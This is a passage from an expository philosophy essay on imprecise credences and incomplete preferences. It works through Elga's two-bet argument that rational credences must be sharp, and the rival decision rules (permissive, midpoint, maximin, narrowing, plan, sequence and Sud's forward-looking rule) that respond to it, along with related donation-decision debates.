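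That objection does not apply to Negative Dominance, which is weaker. Anyone who wants to keep preference gaps and this natural way of valuing marbles and matchsticks must give up either Negative Dominance or independence. Lederman examines a theory that gives up Negative Dominance and a new one of his own that gives up independence, and is not fully satisfied with either. He therefore takes seriously what he calls the "nuclear option", that rational preferences have no gaps.

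## Betting with imprecise credences

Clara and Lederman's collector have gaps in their preferences because they can't weigh one kind of good against another. Someone who cares only about money can have gaps too, if her evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley, James Joyce and others think that no exact number would be reasonable, even for someone with unlimited computing power, because the evidence is too unspecific. On their view the onlooker should have imprecise credences, perhaps a set of probability functions that covers every value from 10% to 80%. Elga uses a pair of bets to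 argue that a perfectly rational person never has such credences.

### Two bets on the rain

In an example of Elga's, Sally cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Suppose her credence that it will rain tomorrow (H) ranges from 10% to 80%. On Bet A, she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. On Bet B, she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. She knows that she will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between.

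If a probability function gives H a probability of x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars.

| Package | Rain | No rain | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A only | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Assume that Sally prefers one package to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in her set. To test the conditional form, let the two acts be refusing A and refusing B:

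- If she refuses B, she may refuse A, because at 80% having A is worse than having nothing.
- If she takes B, she may still refuse A, because at 80% B alone is worth $10 and the pair only $5.
- If she refuses A, she may refuse B, because at 10% having B is worse than having nothing.
- If she takes A, she may still refuse B, because at 10% A alone is worth $12.50 and the pair only $5.

Each refusal is therefore permissible whether or not she makes the other. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing, while taking both would give her $5 whatever the weather. The conditional form fails because Sally's ranking has gaps, just as it failed for Clara when both jobs came with a bonus. It fails even if Sally answers both offers at the same moment.

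Someone with a single probability for rain can't get into this position. Bet A is favourable at any probability below 60% and bet B at any probability above 40%, so at least one of them is always worth taking.

However narrow Sally's range of credences, she could refuse some pair of bets that together guarantee a gain. Taking bet B amounts to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if it rains, and taking bet A amounts to selling such a ticket for $15. On Sally's credence functions the ticket is worth anything from $2.50 to $20, so she needn't buy at $10 or sell at $15. If her credence ran only from 45% to 55%, the ticket would be worth between $11.25 and $13.75, and she would have to take both of Elga's bets. But she could still refuse to buy at $12 and refuse to sell at $13, because both prices fall within that range, and so miss a sure dollar.

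### Why preferences add up and permissions don't

Sally's preferences satisfy additivity. Suppose she prefers gamble X to W, and Z to Y. Then on every function p in her set,

E_p(X) > E_p(W) and E_p(Z) > E_p(Y),

where E_p is the expected value calculated with p. Adding the two lines gives E_p(X + Z) > E_p(W + Y). This holds for every p, so she prefers X and Z together to W and Y together.

Now suppose only that she does *not* prefer X to W, or Z to Y. Then there is some function p on which W is at least as good as X, and some function q on which Y is at least as good as Z. If p and q were the same, we could add the two lines as before. But they may differ, and then there may be no function on which W and Y together are at least as good as X and Z together. The functions that favour refusing bet A put the chance of rain at 60% or more, and those that favour refusing bet B put it at 40% or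 less, so no function favours both refusals.

Sally satisfies additivity and violates the conditional form, while Nora, who would take either of her two bets but not both, does the reverse. Neither principle therefore implies the other. Sally's case also shows that de Finetti's theorem depends on completeness. Her preferences respect sure gains, and adding the same gamble to both options never reverses them, yet no single probability function represents them.

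Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability has an axiom of this kind. The theory can start from the gambles an agent finds *desirable*, those she would rather have than nothing, instead of from probabilities. The axiom is that the sum of two desirable gambles is desirable. If a desirable gamble is one with a positive expected value on every function, Sally obeys the axiom by the proof above. Neither of Elga's bets is desirable to her, but their sum is. The axiom allows this because it covers only sums of desirable gambles. The theory doesn't contain the converse rule that two undesirable gambles make an undesirable pair.

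The addition rule also requires each unit of payoff to be worth the same to the agent. When payoffs are in dollars, each of Nora's bets is desirable but the pair isn't. Enrique Miranda and Marco Zaffalon have developed a nonlinear version of the theory for such cases, with payoffs in money and weaker conditions in place of the rule. A condition that would suit Nora is that if two gambles are desirable, so is a package containing half of each.

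### Elga's case against every rule

Nobody defends rejecting both bets when they are offered together. In *Combining Bets*, a response to an early version of Elga's argument, Chappell (2008) concluded that it can be permissible to reject A and permissible to reject B, but not to reject the two together. He appealed to the principle that it is irrational to knowingly turn down a sure win. Only the offer of both bets is a sure win. If Sally refuses A and is then unexpectedly offered B, she has never been offered a sure win, so she may refuse B as well.

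Elga's case falls between these two. The bets are offered one at a time, so the agent never faces a single choice between both and neither, but she knows about both from the start. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this position takes at least one of the bets. He says he has no further argument for this premise and asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both.

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the premise doesn't follow from the rule against choosing dominated options. At the start, Sally chooses between taking A, which leads to "both" or "A only", and refusing it, which leads to "B only" or "neither". Neither choice dominates the other. Still, most writers on the case accept the premise, and Elga argues that no rule for imprecise credences can satisfy it without some other fault.

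*Permissive* rules, of which Chandler distinguishes several, allow any option that some function in the set supports. *Maximality*, which matches the definition of permission used so far, permits an option unless some alternative beats it on every function. *E-admissibility*, the core of Levi's rule, permits only options that are best on at least one function. (If Sally had only two functions, one at 10% and one at 80%, maximality would permit taking both bets but E-admissibility would not, since A alone is best at 10% and B alone at 80%.) Both rules forbid "neither" when she chooses among the four packages, but allow each refusal when she applies them to one bet at a time.

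Levi accepted this result. He saw no obligation to choose by the same probability function on different occasions, and thought requiring it would make people's judgements too rigid over time. Elga also quotes Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and who commented that cowards may be rational.

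*Strict* rules require Sally to bet as if she had one particular probability. The midpoint rule, for example, sets it at 45%. Bet A is then worth $3.75 and bet B $1.25, so she takes both. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If her evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to require her to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45.

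A worse problem with the midpoint rule is that it doesn't always match the betting of someone with exact probabilities, as Sarah Moss pointed out and Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose a bettor has three probability functions for a horse race. One gives Arrow a 60% chance and Bolt none, another gives Bolt 60% and Arrow none, and the third gives neither horse any chance. The midpoint is 30% for Arrow, 30% for Bolt and 30% for "Arrow or Bolt". If she prices tickets one at a time, she will pay 30 cents for each single ticket and sell the combined ticket for 30 cents, a certain loss of 30 cents.

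Elga then considers three ways of letting Sally's choices affect one another. The first is that she *narrows* her credences when she acts, so that refusing A leaves her with a range of 60% to 80% and she then takes B. But under this rule, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

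Under the *plan* rule, if Sally refuses A, she plans at the same time to take B, and she must then carry out the plan. Under the *sequence* rule, each refusal is permissible but refusing both bets is irrational. Elga argues against both rules by comparing two situations. In one, Sally has refused A and is deciding about B. In the other, B is the only bet she ever gets. Her beliefs about the rain are the same in both, and so is the money she stands to win or lose. Since money is all she cares about, he concludes that rationality can't demand more of her in one situation than in the other. If breaking a plan upset her, that would count against breaking it, but by assumption it doesn't. He says a bare rule against breaking plans is then no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

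This is an argument for separability. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, explains where Elga needs it. Permissions don't combine in general, so a rule that permits Sally to refuse each bet need not permit her to refuse both. But given separability, her refusal of A can't matter once she has made it, so she is as free to refuse B afterwards as she would be if B stood alone. The argument therefore relies on the permission form of agglomeration for sequences, and the sequence rule amounts to denying that form. Jonathan Weisberg objects that Elga switches between treating Sally's answers as one action and as two.

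### Predicting the next choice

Elga had listed *maximin* among the permissive rules. In its version for imprecise credences, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected value, over all the functions in her set, is highest. Offered either bet alone, Sally would refuse it. But if she knows that she follows this rule, she can work out in advance what she will do about B:

| | Lowest expected value of taking B | Lowest expected value of refusing B |
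|---|---|---|
| After taking A | $5 | −$5 |
| After refusing A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will take B if she takes A and refuse B if she refuses A. Her first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so she takes A and then B. Seidenfeld; Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich; Chandler; and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, all made this point or a similar one, and Elga conceded in his errata that his argument does not work against maximin. The rule also treats Sally the same way in the two situations Elga compares, since she refuses B in both.

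Chandler proves the general result. If Sally's lowest credence in rain is above 40%, then after refusing A she will take B, which is favourable on every credence function in her set. If it is 40% or less, the lowest expected value of refusing A is at most zero, while that of taking A is at least $5. His proof assumes she is certain that she will choose rationally next time, remember what she did and keep the same credences. He thinks Elga gives no reason to accept the premise about taking at least one bet without these conditions. They seem harmless in a case about a perfectly rational person with full information, so the important result is that maximin satisfies both them and the premise.

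He also shows that foresight doesn't rescue the permissive rules. Suppose Sally thinks she is equally likely to take B whatever she does about A. Then taking A instead of refusing it changes her expected winnings by 15 − 25x dollars. At 80% that is a loss of $5, so she may refuse A, and later she may refuse B. (Chandler's own calculation has a slip. On the function he uses, taking A is better, but the other function in his example gives the result he wants.)

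Maximin has problems of its own. Elga notes that it can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose Sally can bet on a fair coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50 on every function. Before she decides, a friend who knows how the coin landed and whether it will rain offers to tell her whether the two "match", meaning heads with rain or tails without. If she learns that they match, heads becomes as likely as rain, which could be as low as 10%. If she learns that they don't, heads becomes as likely as no rain, which could be as low as 20%. In both cases the lowest expected value of the bet is negative, so she will refuse it. She would therefore pay nearly $2.50 not to learn whether they match.

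Maximin also gives every package a number, so it ranks them completely and obeys the conditional form. The most Sally may pay for a $100 ticket on rain is exactly $10, and the least she may accept for one is exactly $80. Someone who found it odd for vague evidence to fix one exact price may find it just as odd for the evidence to fix two.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues against the assumption that Sally can predict her own choice. Offered a ticket that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day, most people would waver, then buy or refuse on a whim, and could easily have done the opposite. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of the cases that make imprecise credences plausible. She compares such betting to guessing whether a jar contains at least 150 sweets. Someone who chooses on a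 whim can't work out beforehand what they will choose, so they can't begin the calculation that rescues maximin.

In her view a good rule must both respect this instability and make it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets. She argues that narrowing doesn't respect the instability. Suppose a bookie offers tickets at 50 and 51 cents, loses the betting slips, and starts again five minutes later. A person might buy both tickets the first time and neither the second. If buying had narrowed the person's credences to 51% and above, they would have to buy the cheaper ticket again. The plan and sequence rules can meet both requirements if they apply only to some series of choices, such as Elga's, and not to every pair of offers in a person's life. The comparison between Sally's two situations is still a problem for them.

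Mahtani's objection is strong against maximin as a description of ordinary people. It is weaker against maximin as a standard for perfect rationality, which is what Elga asked for, because someone who follows the rule has no whims to predict. Mahtani raises a similar difficulty for Elga. If having exact credences requires stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational nearly all the time. If it doesn't, someone with exact credences could still refuse both bets.

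### Rejecting a premise

Bradley and Steele's main reply is that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. The strength of this reply depends on which assumption one rejects. Sally may knowingly pass up $5 if one rejects the premise that she must take a bet, while rejecting separability means that a bet she can no longer take affects what she should do next.

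Moss rejects the premise for some cases with the same structure. As Mahtani reports, refusing both offers doesn't seem irrational in these cases because the person *genuinely changes her mind* between them. This usually takes a good deal of time and some psychological effort. Someone might turn down one offer in the spring, struggle with the question for months, and turn down the opposite offer in the autumn. Mahtani accepts this but replies that Elga's case is different. Sally gets the bets in quick succession, on a claim hardly worth agonising over, so her refusing both would be irrational even on Moss's own account. Moss is therefore right that refusing both of two such bets isn't always irrational, but her cases don't show that Sally can rationally do so.

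### Sud's forward-looking rule

Sud accepts all of Elga's requirements and offers a rule that meets them in this case. Separability forbids Sally to let a past refusal affect her choice about B. It doesn't forbid her to think about B while she is choosing about A. She can reason as follows:

1. From here, "both", "A only" and "B only" are acceptable results, and "neither" isn't.
2. When B comes, I will be free to take it or refuse it.
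3. If I refuse A now, I may therefore end up with neither.
4. If I take A now, I will end up with an acceptable result whatever I do next.

So she should take A. Under Sud's rule, an act is permissible if it belongs to some acceptable sequence of acts that starts now. The exception is an act that could lead, through later permissible choices, to an unacceptable sequence when some alternative act could not. For a single bet, the rule is as permissive as Levi's, and for someone with exact credences it reduces to maximising expected value. Sud proves that the rule never leads to an unacceptable sequence when the agent faces a finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same claim.

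The rule also seems to meet both of Mahtani's requirements. Sally can apply it without predicting what she will do about B, and it gives her a reason to take A precisely because she can't predict this.

Oddly, the order of the offers matters. If bet B came first, Sally would have to take B. It is also odd that the rule covers only her own later choices. Suppose Sally's twin, who has the same credences and wants only for Sally to have more money, will decide about B. The rule then lets Sally refuse A, though the money at stake is the same. Sud replies that we judge one person who wastes $5 differently from two people who waste it between them. It would be simpler for the rule to cover other people's later choices too, since the reason for taking A is that the next choice could go either way, and this is just as true when a twin makes that choice.

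Sud himself shows that the rule can't solve the general problem. In his repaired puzzle, a game-show contestant named Michael has no idea whether some claim is true, so his credence in it runs from 0 to 100%. He picks one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. Each cell in the table shows his total if the claim is true, followed by his total if it is false.

| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
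| Door 1 | $13 / $1 | $5 / $9 | $11 / $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 / $6 | $1 / $14 | $7 / $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 / $3 | $4 / $11 | $10 / $9 |

Whether the claim is true or false, doors 1 and 5 together are worse than doors 2 and 6, as are doors 3 and 5, and doors 2 and 4 are worse than doors 1 and 6. Yet each of the later doors, considered on its own, is best on some function. Door 4 adds $4 if the claim is true and costs $4 if it is false, door 5 does the opposite, and door 6 adds $2 for certain. So whichever door Michael opens first, he may later choose one that makes the pair dominated. The same problem arises in Bradley's holiday puzzle, because whichever box the money is put in, the traveller can still take the other one.

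Here is how the rules treat Elga's bets:

| Rule | Bet B alone | Bet B after refusing A | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Optional | Optional | She may pass up a sure $5 |
| Midpoint | Take | Take | Vague evidence fixes an exact price |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse, but she would have taken A | She may pay to avoid information |
| Narrowing | Optional | Take | Her opinion changes without evidence |
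| Plan | Optional | Take | A lost option affects her choice |
| Sequence | Optional | Optional, but it completes an irrational sequence | Permissible steps make an irrational whole |
| Sud's rule | Optional | Optional, but she had to take A | Fails with three options at a time |

### Choosing among whole plans

Since 2024, people who use expected value to decide where to donate have taken up this debate, because imprecise credences are a natural way to represent uncertainty about a donation's long-run effects. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that requiring agents to perform well, or to avoid dominated choices, rules out very few beliefs or ways of deciding. An agent with imprecise credences can avoid sure losses by choosing among whole plans, for instance with Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality.

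A commenter answered that choosing among plans may leave such an agent with less freedom than she expects. Suppose her friend is about to give $1,000 to a cause. He will give $2,000 if she recommends it and nothing if she advises against it. She has no idea whether the cause does good or harm overall. She is equally likely to learn a small point in its favour or an equally small point against it, and neither would settle the question. Recommending the cause after good news is neither better nor worse than staying silent, and the same is true of advising against it after bad news. But a plan to do one or the other, depending on the news, keeps the expected donation at $1,000 and shifts the money towards the situation where the cause looks slightly better. On every function, this plan is better than always staying silent.

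This example has the structure of Elga's bets. Each piece of advice is a gamble on whether the cause is good, but the two together give a small sure gain. The example also shows that being permitted to ignore each consideration separately doesn't mean one may ignore them all together. The reply in the discussion was that looking for such news has its own side effects, which may be just as hard to assess. The example therefore applies only to news that comes without effort and advice that has no other important effects.

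Grilo's post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026) summarised and endorsed Elga's article, and a longer exchange followed. Evan LaForge replied, much as Chappell had, that someone who knows bet B is coming should choose among all four packages and rule out "neither". LaForge applied this to donors, who may be unsure whether either of two projects does more good than harm and still find a combination that beats doing nothing. Grilo answered that spreading money around can make sense with exact probabilities too, because extra spending on one project usually achieves less and less. Both are right, but LaForge's reason is different, because it relies on the possibility that the errors in the two projects cancel, as they do in Elga's bets.

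Michael St Jules proposed taking bet A first to exclude the bad result, which is Sud's reasoning. Grilo objected that imprecise credences were supposed to leave A optional. St Jules replied that they do when A is the only decision, but here it isn't. That seems a good answer, since what is permissible depends on what other options are available.

Another commenter cited Hammond's theorem, which implies that anyone who chooses the best plan, carries it out and accepts separability must have complete preferences. A defender of imprecise credences who wants Sally to choose among plans therefore has to deny that her two situations call for the same treatment.

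This consequence seems acceptable. If Sally refuses A and then takes B, she doesn't act against any of her preferences, because B is favourable on every credence function above 40%. She can use her earlier refusal to settle a choice that her credences leave open, as Yan allows Clara to do with the bonus she turned down. Elga can reply that she isn't *required* to do so, and that refusing both bets is therefore permissible. But this follows only if a sequence of permissible choices is always permissible. Rejecting that principle is a smaller concession than concluding that nobody can rationally have vague opinions about the contents of a stranger's bag.

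### What to settle before the first bet

Someone in Sally's position doesn't have to find an exact probability before she acts. She should list the offers she knows are coming that depend on the same facts, work out the total payoff of each package, and rule out any package that another beats on every probability function she takes seriously. With Elga's bets, this rules out only rejecting both.

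She must then decide how to avoid the packages she has ruled out. If she trusts herself to remember, she may refuse A and resolve to take B. If she doesn't, or if somebody else will make the next decision, she should take A, after which either taking or refusing B is acceptable. If no first step is safe, she also has to settle part of the later choice, but only part. For example, Michael can open door 1 first as long as he rules out door 5, and he may leave the choice between doors 4 and 6 until he gets there.

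Sally may leave open which of the surviving packages she ends up with, and how she would respond to offers she has no reason to expect. If such an offer does come, the new package includes the bets she still holds but not the ones she refused. New evidence can also cancel a resolution. Suppose Sally refuses A, intending to take B, and then an unexpected forecast lowers her credence range for rain to between 10% and 30%. Bet B now loses money on average according to every probability function in her set, so she should refuse it, even though she will then have refused both bets.
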